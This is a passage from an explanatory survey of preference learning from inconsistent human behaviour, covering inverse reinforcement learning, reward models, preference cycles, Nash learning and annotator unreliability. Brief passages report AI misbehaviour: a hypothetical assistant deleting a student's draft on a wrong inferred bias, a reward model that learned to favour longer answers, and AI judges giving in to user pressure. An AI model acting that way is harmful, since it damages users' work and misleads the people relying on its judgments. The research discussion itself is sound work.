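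MacFarlane (2014), in *Assessment Sensitivity*, adds that people normally call food tasty only if they have tried it. Even if we like fried chicken and a trusted critic tells us that fried rattlesnake tastes just like it, it would be odd to call the rattlesnake tasty before trying it. He also thinks that the truth of such claims depends on the tastes of whoever is assessing them, at the time they assess them. So he thinks someone who used to love fish sticks and now dislikes them should take back her old claim that they were tasty, although she was entitled to make it then. It is disputed whether ordinary speakers feel any such obligation. An assistant choosing her dinner tonight doesn't need to settle this, because both philosophers would tell it to use her present taste.

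### Curry ice cream

Suppose the diner who likes curry and ice cream prefers curry flavour to vanilla and ice cream to stew. If her network has no link between flavour and type of dish, the best option is curry ice cream, for the same reason that wine and driving was the best combination. If her preferred flavour depends on the dish, with curry for stew and vanilla for ice cream, the best option is vanilla ice cream.

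Both networks are consistent, and if nobody has ever offered her curry ice cream or vanilla stew, both can also fit every order she has placed. The assistant needed to find out whether to include the link, but the rules of inference work only after somebody has decided that. The assistant has to ask her, or know what most people think of curry ice cream.

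## Can a learner recover what a person wants from inconsistent behaviour?

Suppose the diner says she wants to eat well but orders crisps every night. She may mean it and lose her self-control in the evening. She may like crisps best and talk about healthy food because people expect her to. Or she may press "reorder" out of habit. All three explanations predict that she will order crisps again tomorrow, but an assistant that takes over her ordering should choose a salad if her self-control is failing and crisps if she likes them best. If she is acting out of habit, the assistant can't learn what she would enjoy from her past orders.

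If people always chose the best way to get what they want, an AI assistant could conclude that a woman who chooses crisps every night wants crisps. But people make mistakes, so the assistant has to infer both what she wants and how she goes wrong from her behaviour alone.

### Goals and planners

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) treat behaviour as the result of a goal and a planner. The goal is a reward function, which scores each action in each situation. The planner is the process that turns the goal into behaviour, including the person's biases, false beliefs and forgetfulness.

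behaviour = planner(goal)

The learner has to work backwards from the behaviour to the other two. Armstrong and Mindermann make this as easy as possible by assuming the learner already knows what the person would do in every situation, even ones that have never come up. It could predict what the diner would order from any menu, whatever her mood, so watching her for longer would teach it nothing.

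It still couldn't tell what she wants. For any behaviour and any goal, some planner turns that goal into that behaviour, because a planner may simply ignore the goal. Three combinations fit whatever a person does:

- A perfect planner with the goal of doing exactly what she did. The goal gives 1 point to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the highest score.
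- A perverse planner with the opposite goal. The goal gives −1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else, and the planner picks the lowest score.
- A planner that ignores goals, with no goal at all. Every action scores 0, and she orders crisps anyway.

Nobody would take these three explanations seriously as accounts of a person, but they all fit the evidence perfectly and imply different choices of dinner. If she is a perfect planner, the assistant should keep ordering crisps. If she is a perverse one, it should order anything else, and if she has no goal, it doesn't matter what it orders.

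Researchers already knew that behaviour doesn't fully reveal a goal, but the ambiguities they knew about are less serious. Doubling every score, for example, changes no decision. The learner can resolve other ambiguities by watching a perfect planner in enough different environments. Watching a fallible person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the learner still doesn't know which actions are mistakes.

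The assistant can't rely on a cautious strategy either. Its regret is the difference between the best possible result for a goal and the result it gets. Armstrong and Mindermann use a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the assistant does, there is some goal for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Suppose the only dishes are crisps and salad, scores run from −1 to 1, and the person loves one dish (1) and hates the other (−1). An assistant that chooses by tossing a coin scores 0 on average, so its regret is 1. That is half the largest possible regret of 2, which it would get by always choosing the dish the person hates.

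### Why the simplest account is no better

When several explanations fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a full description of something. Their argument then goes as follows:

1. Any goal and planner that fit the diner's behaviour also generate it. Given a program for the pair, one more instruction ("run the planner on the goal") produces her behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself.
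2. A few extra instructions turn a program for her behaviour into any of the three absurd pairs. All three are therefore close to the shortest possible.
3. Any pair has an opposite, in which the goal has a minus sign and the planner does the reverse of what it did before. The two minus signs cancel, so the behaviour is the same and the program is hardly any longer.

If the shortest program for her behaviour is 1,000 lines long and each extra step takes five lines, every pair must be at least 995 lines long, and an absurd pair can be only about 1,005 lines long.

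A sensible account such as "she wants salad but can't resist crisps" is much shorter than a list of every order she would ever place, but that need not favour it over the absurd pairs. If it summarizes her behaviour that well, it is also a short program for her behaviour, and the absurd pairs can be built from it.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible account is longer, because it must also specify which of her choices were mistakes and how bad each one was. For the students who named higher prices after writing down higher digits, a full account has to give the size of the digits' effect for each person and each product, and people disagree about such things. This part is a conjecture, supported by examples but not by a proof. The argument about opposites doesn't depend on it and is worrying enough, since the learner can't use simplicity even to work out whether the diner likes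 or hates what she is trying to get.

The result assumes a reasonable programming language, since somebody could invent one that writes the right answer as a single symbol. Simplicity still doesn't identify the right answer if we count a program's running time as well as its length. Requiring the goal and the planner to be about equally complex doesn't help either, because one could describe half of the diner's life with the goalless pair and the other half with the perfect planner.

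Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs "normative assumptions" about which goals are likely or what counts as a mistake. Each method for learning from fallible people therefore has to get an assumption from somewhere other than their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann still expect that a few such assumptions, plus enough data, might be sufficient.

### Mostly rational, with random mistakes

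The most common assumption is that people's mistakes are random, as in the Bradley–Terry model. In the general form, called Boltzmann rationality, the probability of an action is proportional to

e^(β × value of the action)

where β measures how reliably the person picks better actions. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and at a very high β she almost always picks the best option. With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula.

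This assumption excludes the perverse planner and, for any β above 0, the planner that ignores goals. But no amount of behaviour can show that people choose better options more often. If the diner's mistakes all go in the same direction, the learner gets the wrong answer and becomes surer of it every night. Suppose she values salad one point more than crisps but eats crisps 30 nights in a row. The formula gives crisps a 27% chance on any one night, so the chance of 30 in a row is less than one in a hundred million billion. The learner will therefore conclude that she prefers crisps.

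*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) gives the example of someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wants to quit. A learner could predict the smoking very well without knowing what the person values. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. A learner that treats mistakes as random error can't tell whether the student underestimated the work and wanted to finish sooner, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later.

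Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Learning (meta-)preferences* lists cases that are hard to model as true preferences plus noise:

- People procrastinate, although they would generally prefer to get on with the task.
- Most people who survive a suicide attempt never make another.
- People can be prejudiced without wanting to be, and often without knowing that they are.
- Many people who want to be consistent aren't.
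- Young people don't want the preferences they should expect to have when they are old.
- People tend to take on the preferences of their social group.
- Addicts may want to stay addicted, though they would have wanted never to start if they hadn't become addicted.
- What people say they want often conflicts with what they choose.
- People want to hold certain beliefs, or at least not to lose them, as with religious faith.

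The list mixes different problems. Procrastination looks like a mistake that always runs in the same direction, so averaging over more days won't remove it. The young person and the addict may not be making a mistake, since each has one set of preferences now and would have another at a different time or with a different past. Armstrong argues that observed behaviour gives an AI system no principled way to choose a solution to these conflicts, though he doesn't claim that none exists. If the system assumes that people know what they want and pursue it, it could equally well take either their words or their actions as showing what they want.

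### Building in a known bias

Evans and colleagues replaced random error with a bias towards immediate enjoyment, which Read and van Leeuwen had expected in their snack experiment. In their model, a reward that arrives after a delay d counts for 1/(1 + kd) of its full value, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1 and delays are in hours. The diner gets 10 points from crisps as she eats them. A salad gives her 2 points as she eats it and 12 more an hour later from feeling well.

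| When she orders | Crisps | Salad | She orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the table | 10 | 2 + 12/2 = 8 | Crisps |
| Nine hours ahead | 10/10 = 1 | 2/10 + 12/11 ≈ 1.3 | Salad |

Ordering crisps at the table and salad in the morning therefore shows both that she is impatient and that salad gives her more in total. A learner that accounted only for random error would have to treat one of the two orders as a mistake.

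Evans and colleagues tested this idea on simple maps of a town with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. On one map, Alice takes the shortest route to the café, comes to a donut store on the way and goes in. The other branch is closer to where she started, so she probably didn't set out for a donut. Beth takes a longer route to the café that avoids the donut store, as someone might if she knew she could give in.

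In another test, an imaginary diner ate at the donut store twice and at the café once, taking Beth's route. The program gave a 59% probability that she preferred the café, because the detour suggested she was avoiding temptation. Of 50 people who saw the same maps, 54% also thought she preferred the café. A program that did not allow for the bias inferred that she preferred donuts. The test shows that the first program can reason somewhat as people do, though both percentages are close to an even split. Nobody can check whether its conclusion was right, because the diner was imaginary.

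The learner's assumption here comes from how the model is defined: the undiscounted total is what a person wants, and her impatience is a bias. Alice's route would fit equally well if she cared more about the present and saw nothing wrong with that. A diner who orders crisps every night and never orders ahead or takes a detour shows no sign of a struggle for the program to interpret.

Assuming the wrong bias can be worse than assuming none. Shah and colleagues imagine a system that assumes the student with the late paper is impatient, when he had misjudged how long the work would take. The system infers that he enjoys writing late into the night, and deletes his draft so that he can write it again.

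A learner that knows how a person is biased can sometimes learn more about what she wants than if she were perfectly rational. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), two rewards lie near a dangerous hole. A rational person walks away from the hole whichever reward she prefers, so her route reveals nothing about her preference. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the reward she values more, which shows the learner her preference.

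### Learning the biases from data

Since nobody has a complete list of human biases, Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to learn how people plan. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, but with this assumption alone, the network could still mistake someone who pursues a goal well for someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. They therefore tried two further assumptions. One was that the person's goal is known for some tasks, and they trained the network on those first. The other was that the person plans almost perfectly, so they started with a network that planned this way and then adjusted it to fit the person's behaviour.

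The "people" were twelve kinds of simulated agent that moved around small mazes. Some planned perfectly, and others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or erratic. The score is the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the goal the network inferred.

| What the learner assumed | Average share of possible reward |
|---|---|
| The agent plans perfectly | 67.0% |
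| The agent makes random errors | 79.7% |
| The agent plans as it did in tasks with known goals | 89.5% |
| The agent is close to rational, and the network learns the rest | 86.4% |
| Nothing about how rational the agent is | 2.6% |

The network with no built-in assumption about rationality was nearly useless for inferring what an agent wanted, but it was the best at predicting what the agent would do. In new mazes it predicted 72.4% of the perfect planners' moves, compared with 63.6% for the network that started out close to rational. Its score for inferring goals was 2.6% for all twelve kinds of agent. We would expect this if training fitted all the behaviour by adjusting the planner and hardly changed the goal, which would make the network a working example of Armstrong and Mindermann's planner that ignores goals.

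Learning the biases worked less well than these averages suggest. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning method, the share of reward for agents that planned perfectly rose from under 90% to 98.1%. The network's approximations lost more reward than learning the biases gained. Better networks should reduce that loss, but the learner would still need a starting assumption.

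To use known goals for the diner, the assistant would need cases in which it already knows what she wants. For example, it might know that she wants to catch a particular train, and observe whether she leaves too late. It would then have to assume that she makes the same kind of mistake about dinner. Shah and colleagues call this a strong assumption, because people probably have different biases in different kinds of task.

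Narrower problems are easier. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) analyses separate yes-or-no decisions in which the learner needs to find only how a person weighs one kind of mistake against the other. For example, a diner with a peanut allergy might weigh missing a good meal against falling ill. The paper gives conditions under which a learner can recover her exact trade-off even if she decides imperfectly, and finds that uncertain decisions make this easier. Almost everyone would eat a dish that is obviously safe and refuse one full of peanuts, so her choices about doubtful dishes reveal the most about her trade-off. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because the paper restricts both what she might want and how she might err.

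### Asking people about their mistakes

The diner has said that she wants to eat healthily. To settle the question by believing her, the assistant has to assume that she is sincere and that her judgment about her choices counts for more than the choices do. Her behaviour can't establish either assumption, because talking is also behaviour. A goal of pleasing whoever is listening would explain what she says as well as a goal of eating healthily would.

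People also change their minds about what was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1974 study in which Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about Allais's gambles. The participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some reversed their view after hearing an argument for the other side. Even the order of the questions can affect how people judge their own values. The diner may regret the crisps at breakfast and defend them at dinner, so the assistant needs a further assumption about which judgment to trust. Armstrong suggests that AI systems should model people's preferences about their own preferences, but warns that a system could influence the answers by choosing what to ask.

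Still, people often agree about when someone has made a mistake. When a man runs for a bus and misses it, nobody concludes that he wanted to miss it. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their result applies to human observers too, so people must share assumptions that they didn't get from watching behaviour alone. This makes testimony more promising than the other methods, because an AI system could learn from what people say and write which actions they tend to regard as mistakes. Its designers would still be assuming that those judgments are right.

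A learner could also look at how a person reaches her decisions. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice has an excellent poker hand that Bob can beat only with four tens, but he is betting as if he has them. She stays in. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would show which she wanted. If Alice were a computer program, the learner could read her reasoning in the code, provided that a variable called "chance of winning" really stood for that. With a human, the learner would first have to work out what the activity in her brain represents.

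### How wrong can an assumption be?

Every assumption about human planning will be somewhat wrong, so it matters which errors are harmless. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) answer this question for a learner with unlimited data. They call an error harmless if the goal the learner infers is equivalent to the true one. One standard of equivalence requires both goals to have the same best course of action, and a stricter one requires them to rank all courses of action in the same order.

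Skalse and Abate prove that a wrong model is harmless only if the person behaves exactly as the model would with an equivalent goal. The model must also be good enough to find an equivalent goal when it is right. Suppose the diner picks curry over pasta 73% of the time. A learner that assumes β = 1 infers that curry is worth one point more. If her β is 2, the true difference is half a point. But the learner doubles every difference, so it still correctly ranks her dishes and predicts which gambles between them she would prefer.

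A consistent temptation can mislead the learner. Suppose salad is worth one point more to her than crisps, but in the evening greasy food gets three extra points in her decisions. She then behaves like someone who values crisps two points above salad, and a learner that assumes her errors are random will infer that she does. The analysis already allows for unlimited data, so observing more evenings won't correct the mistake.

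Under the stricter standard, only three kinds of difference between goals are harmless:

- Multiplying all the rewards by the same positive number.
- Giving credit early and taking it back later, such as one point for opening the menu and minus one for closing it (with an adjustment if later rewards count for less).
- Moving reward between the possible results of an action without changing the average. If a restaurant gets an order right half the time, one can add a point for the right dish and subtract one for the wrong dish.

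The last rule also allows any reward for results that never happen. Two goals can therefore be equivalent at today's restaurants but lead the assistant to recommend different orders when a new one opens, so an error that was harmless where the assistant learned may do harm in a new setting.

### Value, attention and habit

Xing's July 2026 paper brings the problem to the comparisons that people make when they help to train AI systems. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, supposes that a person's choice between two options depends on three things:

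log odds of choosing A over B = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so 0 means an even chance and 2 means 88%. The default is any pull towards one option that doesn't depend on its value, such as habit, position on the screen or an eye-catching format. Attention measures how much the difference in value affects the choice. It can't be negative, which rules out perverse planners from the start.

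It isn't enough. If the diner orders crisps instead of salad on 88% of nights, all three accounts of her behaviour fit:

| Account | Default pull towards crisps | Attention | Value of crisps minus value of salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes crisps better | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| She likes salad better but gives in | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| She orders out of habit | 2 | 0 | Anything |

Each row gives log odds of 2. More generally, Xing proves that for any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, any set of values and any levels of attention, some set of defaults reproduces those probabilities exactly. Neither more choices of the same kind nor a more flexible model can separate values, attention and defaults.

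If there are no defaults, the more popular option in each pair is the better one, but the choices don't show by how much. Log odds of 0.2 could come from a difference of 0.2 and full attention, or from a difference of 20 and attention of 0.01. Xing is most concerned about the second case, in which one AI answer contains a serious flaw that few people notice. The nearly even vote then looks like evidence that the answers are equally good. Uneven attention can also make a Bradley–Terry fit rank the worse of two answers higher, even when most people chose the better answer in every pair. Showing answers in random order would balance out a habit of picking the first one, but not a habit of picking the more confident one.

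Uneven attention should also produce vote shares that no single set of scores can fit. Xing looked for this in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of language models. About 4.2% of the pattern in the log odds was cyclical, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where votes depended only on scores and chance (p = 0.008). Uneven attention is only one possible cause. The votes combine many people and questions, so the cycles may come from mixing different rankings, as with the professor's choices of meeting place.

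Xing recommends recording how long people take to answer, because response times carry information that choices lack. In the supporting experiment, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. Their answers revealed almost nothing about how much closer one bar was, but their speed revealed a little more. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Larger differences were also easier to see in this task, so the experiment can't show whether response times would expose a large difference that people fail to notice.

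## What does a reward model learn from inconsistent judgments?

Suppose a chatbot can give three answers, A, B and C, to the same question. Annotators, the people developers pay to judge AI outputs, compare the answers two at a time. They choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two-thirds of the time. A reward model has to turn these judgments into one score for each answer.

No scores can fit the judgments of annotators who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by odds of two to one. Those odds are log odds of 0.69, and under the Bradley–Terry model the log odds for a pair equal the difference between the two scores. So A would have to score 0.69 above B, B 0.69 above C, and C 0.69 above A. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) point out in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* that the annotators' log odds add up to 2.08 around the cycle, while the differences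 between any three scores add up to 0.

The reward model fits these judgments best when it gives all three answers the same score. Each answer wins two-thirds of its comparisons with one of the other answers and a third with the other, so it wins half overall. Raising A's score would improve the model's predictions of A's wins over B, but it would worsen its predictions of A's losses to C by slightly more. With equal scores, the model predicts a 50% chance for every pair, although the true rates are 67% and 33%. It would learn the same scores if the annotators had chosen at random.

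### Consistent people can produce a cycle

Three annotators with perfectly consistent rankings are enough to produce these data:

| Annotator's ranking | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |

Two of the three annotators choose A over B, two choose B over C, and two choose C over A. Each annotator has one of the rankings that the professor used on her three teaching days. A cycle in pooled data therefore doesn't show that any annotator is inconsistent. One person with a cyclic preference who followed it two-thirds of the time would produce the same figures.

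A strong enough cycle would mean that at least some annotators were inconsistent, provided that the sample was large and each pair went to a random selection of people. For example, if annotators chose A over B, B over C and C over A 70% of the time each, the rates would violate the triangle inequality, which holds whenever each annotator ranks the options consistently, even if their rankings differ.

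*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) explains that pooled comparisons often can't show how many people favour each answer. Suppose half of one group of annotators rank three answers A, B, C from best to worst, and the other half rank them C, B, A. In a second group, half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B. Every pair of answers splits evenly in both groups, but A is the favourite of half the people in the first group and of nobody in the second. To tell the groups apart, developers would have to record who made each judgment and ask each person about more than one pair.

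A reward model that distinguishes answers more finely doesn't solve the problem. The model turns each answer into a list of numbers, called a representation, and calculates the score from that. If a crude model gives A and C the same representation, it has to give them the same score, so it misses the annotators' preference for C over A. A finer model can tell all three answers apart, but still no set of scores fits all the comparisons.

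Dong and colleagues prove that a reward model's avoidable error is the sum of the error from what its representation leaves out and the error from preferences that no set of scores could fit. Finer representations reduce the first error but tend to increase the second. In tests on joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers, the total was often lowest for a representation of intermediate size. Each person in the sushi data gave a single ranking, so any cycles there must have come from combining different people's rankings.

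### Models that can represent a cycle

One alternative is a pairwise preference model, which takes two answers at once and estimates the chance that people prefer the first. Its estimates for different pairs don't have to fit one ranking, so it can predict 67% for each comparison in the circle. However, it can require many more calculations. To choose among 64 answers, an ordinary reward model computes 64 scores, while a pairwise model has 2,016 pairs to compare.

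Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, discuss a cheaper version called the general preference model. It gives each answer its own list of numbers and combines two lists in a formula whose result changes sign when the answers swap places. In the simplest case, we can picture each answer as a point on a circle:

log odds of choosing A over B = strength × sine of the angle from A to B

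If A, B and C are 120 degrees apart, each angle has a sine of 0.87. With a strength of 0.8, the log odds are 0.69 for A over B, B over C and C over A, as in the data.

But suppose people prefer a fourth answer, D, to all three. D has no place on the circle, because a point can beat only points in the half-circle ahead of it, and A, B and C are spread around the whole circle. Longer lists of numbers can represent more patterns of preference, but Huang and colleagues prove that for any fixed length, some cycles can't be represented together with an answer that beats everything in them. They therefore add an ordinary score to the formula, so that D can win on its score while A, B and C still form a cycle.

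This kind of model predicts what people would choose, but it doesn't determine which answer the chatbot should give. RLHF trains a chatbot to produce high-scoring answers, and here there may be no highest score. In 2024 Rémi Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the choice as a game between two chatbots, each trying to produce answers that people prefer to the other's. The method searches for a way of answering that no rival could beat more than half the time.

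A chatbot that always answered A would lose two-thirds of the time to one that always answered C. The solution is to give each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, this chatbot ties when it gives A, wins a third of the time when it gives B, and wins two-thirds of the time when it gives C, for an average of 50%. By symmetry, the same is true against a rival that always answers B or C.

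In practice, both methods also penalize the chatbot for moving away from how it answered before this training. Suppose it originally gave A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each. With three equal scores, RLHF would leave these percentages unchanged. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) sets out a version of Nash learning that uses the log odds as payoffs. With this method, the chatbot would end up giving A about 88% of the time, B 3% and C 9%. C gains because it beats A, the most common answer, and B loses because A beats it.

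The methods can also disagree when there is no cycle. Suppose 60% of annotators rank the answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the others by 60% to 40%, so Nash learning without the penalty always gives A. If annotators compare every pair equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their average win rate, so RLHF gives B, which wins 70% of its comparisons, while A wins 60% and C 20%. A isn't obviously the better choice, since 40% of the annotators rank it last and nobody ranks B lower than second.

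Nash learning also doesn't give answers in proportion to how many people want them. Kim and colleagues consider a choice between two answers. Without the penalty, both methods give the majority's answer every time, even if the split is 51% to 49%. The even split in the cycle matched the share of annotators who ranked each answer first only because of how that example was set up.

Koriyama and Liang also describe Nash learning as inherently more pessimistic than RLHF because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent. That is an odd goal for a chatbot, since its users aren't trying to beat it. They prove that when scores can fit almost all of the preferences, Nash learning gives roughly the same result as RLHF with a reward based on average preferences, plus a small correction. Only about 4% of the pattern in the Chatbot Arena votes that Xing analysed was cyclical, so switching methods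 might change little for similar data. But those votes compare whole chatbots over many questions, and preferences between answers to a single question could be more cyclical.

The measured gains are modest. Huang and colleagues trained three kinds of preference model on the same data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick good answers from a set of candidates.

| Preference model | Built on a language model with 2 billion parameters | Built on one with 8 billion |
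|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| General preference model (best version) | 56.4% | 70.1% |
| Hybrid with a separate score (best version) | 57.6% | 71.0% |

The general preference model was no better than Bradley–Terry on the larger language model. The hybrid was about a point better than either, but design details mattered almost as much. Removing one technical constraint lowered the average of one version of the hybrid by 1.0 point and raised that of another by 0.6. Huang and colleagues stress the hybrid's advantage in the category with several equally good answers. Every percentage in that category is a multiple of 1/102, so the hybrid's lead there on the larger model probably comes from one test item.

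Chatbots trained with the hybrid improved more. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult prompts, the best one built on the smaller preference model had a win rate of 46.8%, compared with 40.9% for one trained with Bradley–Terry. But the first chatbot also used a new training method, and other AI models judged the responses. Neither benchmark tests whether people's preferences are cyclic. Huang and colleagues separately tested whether the hybrid could learn cycles, using ones they had constructed from existing ratings. It learned them well, so it can represent cycles, but the test doesn't show how often developers will encounter them.

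### Would annotators notice if someone swapped their choice?

All these methods assume that each judgment records something the annotator prefers, which psychologists have reason to doubt. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues asked people to choose between faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the rejected one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many gave confident reasons for a choice they hadn't made. The researchers called this choice blindness.

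Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, repeated the test with AI answers. Fifty people recruited online each compared 20 pairs of answers and had to explain their choice for half of them. The explanation page showed one answer, labeled as their choice. Four times per person, the page showed the answer they had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected, and 39 of the 50 people never objected.

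In one case, a participant had chosen an answer explaining how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The page then swapped in the other answer, which claimed that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it as specific and accurate. Of all the participants' explanations, 21% fitted the swapped-in answer in this way, and another 35.5% were too vague to fit one answer more than the other.

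However, failing to notice a swap doesn't show that the first choice was arbitrary. A person can have a good reason for choosing an answer and forget a minute later which answer they chose, especially after reading several similar pairs. Others may notice the swap but say nothing because they assume the website made a mistake. In the questionnaire afterwards, nine people who had never objected to a swap described the swaps. 34.5% of the explanations still fitted the answer the person had originally chosen, which suggests that part of the first judgment remained.

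The swaps also came after people had chosen. The original choices would be the training labels, and the experiment gives no direct evidence that they were wrong. A better test, which Wu lists among the next steps, would show people the same pair again later. The result is more troubling for Keswani and colleagues' proposal to collect people's reasons along with their choices. If one explanation in five describes the merits of an answer the person rejected, these explanations are poor evidence of why people chose as they did.

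Developers increasingly use language models instead of people as judges. Wu told 15 models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, that they had chosen the answer they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected the mistake, while the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time. The models caught the mistake partly because their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the conversation contained only their choice, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, although six models still caught nearly every mistake. The models gave in to pressure much more often than to misinformation. When a user disagreed and asked them to reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. Newer models may be more resistant, but AI judges can have unstable preferences too.

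### How much damage do wrong labels do?

Wu separately tested the effect of wrong labels on reward models by reversing a random share of the 160,800 comparisons in the training data, which the AI company Anthropic had published. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers in a small model. In a larger model, the gap halved when 33% were reversed.

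Accuracy, the share of new pairs in which the model scores the preferred answer higher, barely changed when few labels were reversed. In the small model it fell by 0.9 percentage points when Wu reversed 10% of the labels, 2.5 points at 20%, 4.5 points at 30% and 17.4 points at 50%. A developer who checked only accuracy could easily miss the 0.9-point drop. The 4.5-point drop is larger than it looks, because the model was only about 17 points better than guessing before any labels were reversed, so it lost about a quarter of that advantage.

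Randomly reversing some labels shrinks the gap between the scores a reward model gives two answers. With enough data, it never changes their order as long as fewer than half the labels are reversed. Suppose annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, which is log odds of 2.2. If someone reverses a random fifth of the labels, A wins 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of the time, and the log odds fall to 1.05. The gap between the scores roughly halves, but A is still ahead, so the model's accuracy on this pair doesn't change.

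The errors shrink the gaps between scores unevenly, which matters because uniform shrinkage could be undone by multiplying every score by the same number. A 60% preference drops to 56% under the same errors and keeps about 60% of its log odds, while the 90% preference keeps less than half. The model therefore underestimates how much stronger the 90% preference is. With limited data, random errors also reverse some close comparisons.

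To see whether this affects a chatbot's answers, Wu generated 64 candidate answers to each of 200 prompts, selected the one each reward model scored highest, and scored the selected answers with a model trained on the original labels. The benefit of choosing from more candidates shrank as the share of reversed labels grew and disappeared at 50%, as expected, because labels that are wrong half the time contain no information. More worryingly, even the reward model trained on those labels gave its selected answers higher scores as the number of candidates grew. It had largely learned to score longer answers higher, and this was not apparent from its scores.

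Real mistakes are unlikely to be random, because people waver most when two options are close. Wu found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest gaps did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. But this test is harsher than ordinary wavering. Somebody who can't decide between two answers picks the worse one about half the time, whereas Wu reversed every label in the group, which trained the model on the opposite of what people had chosen.

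### Answers without opinions

Some labels may not reflect a preference even when nobody has tampered with them. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people gave almost unrelated answers when interviewers asked them the same political question months apart. He concluded that they had no opinion but answered anyway. Survey researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish non-attitudes from three other kinds of response. They illustrate the distinction with PRISM, a dataset in which people rated chatbot replies on a scale up to 100 and sometimes rated the same reply more than once.

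| Kind of response | What lies behind it | One person's ratings of the same reply |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | 10, 50 and 100 for a greeting |
| Constructed preference | A judgment put together on the spot | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | Confusion or inattention | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the user's words |
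| Genuine preference | A real view, though it may not be fully settled | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement |

One proposal for telling genuine preferences, non-attitudes and constructed preferences apart is to repeat a question on another day, with different wording, or with the options in a different order. Another check is whether the person's answers to related questions are consistent. Stable answers are more likely to reflect a genuine preference. Answers that change over time suggest a non-attitude, and answers that change with the wording suggest a constructed preference.

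Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in PRISM where the same person rated identical replies at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and only one as a genuine preference. The 57% share of non-attitudes applies only to these inconsistent ratings, not to all annotations. The classification also depends on their judgment of which replies people could plausibly care about. They counted every inconsistent rating of a generic exchange as a non-attitude because they could think of no preference that would explain it.

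The effect of wording was also tested using a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts asked for the same thing in different words. A person's two ratings for a pair were no more than 15 points apart in about 71% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 and another version of the same request 0.

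When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority's judgment of whether a prompt was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, a difference that averaging would not remove as it tends to remove random errors. A developer who weights everyone's ratings equally would get a more permissive system than one who uses only the consistent annotators' ratings.

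It is less clear which developer would be right. Someone who rates every prompt 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who makes finer distinctions has more room to vary. This could explain part of the link between consistency and high harm ratings, even if people who give high ratings are no better at judging harm. Removing any group of annotators will also flip some close verdicts, so a fair test would compare removing the inconsistent annotators with removing the same number at random. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether filtering or down-weighting inconsistent annotators leads to better reward models. The 18.6% figure also comes from ratings, so it can't be applied to the pairwise choices that Bradley–Terry models use.

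They also concede that many comparisons in RLHF involve clear differences in quality, about which people probably have stable preferences. An annotator can choose working code over broken code without a settled view of what helpfulness means. The doubts apply mainly to ambiguous or value-laden questions, such as whether a reply is politically neutral or a joke is offensive. These are a minority of cases in some datasets, but they are the ones where developers most want to learn people's values.

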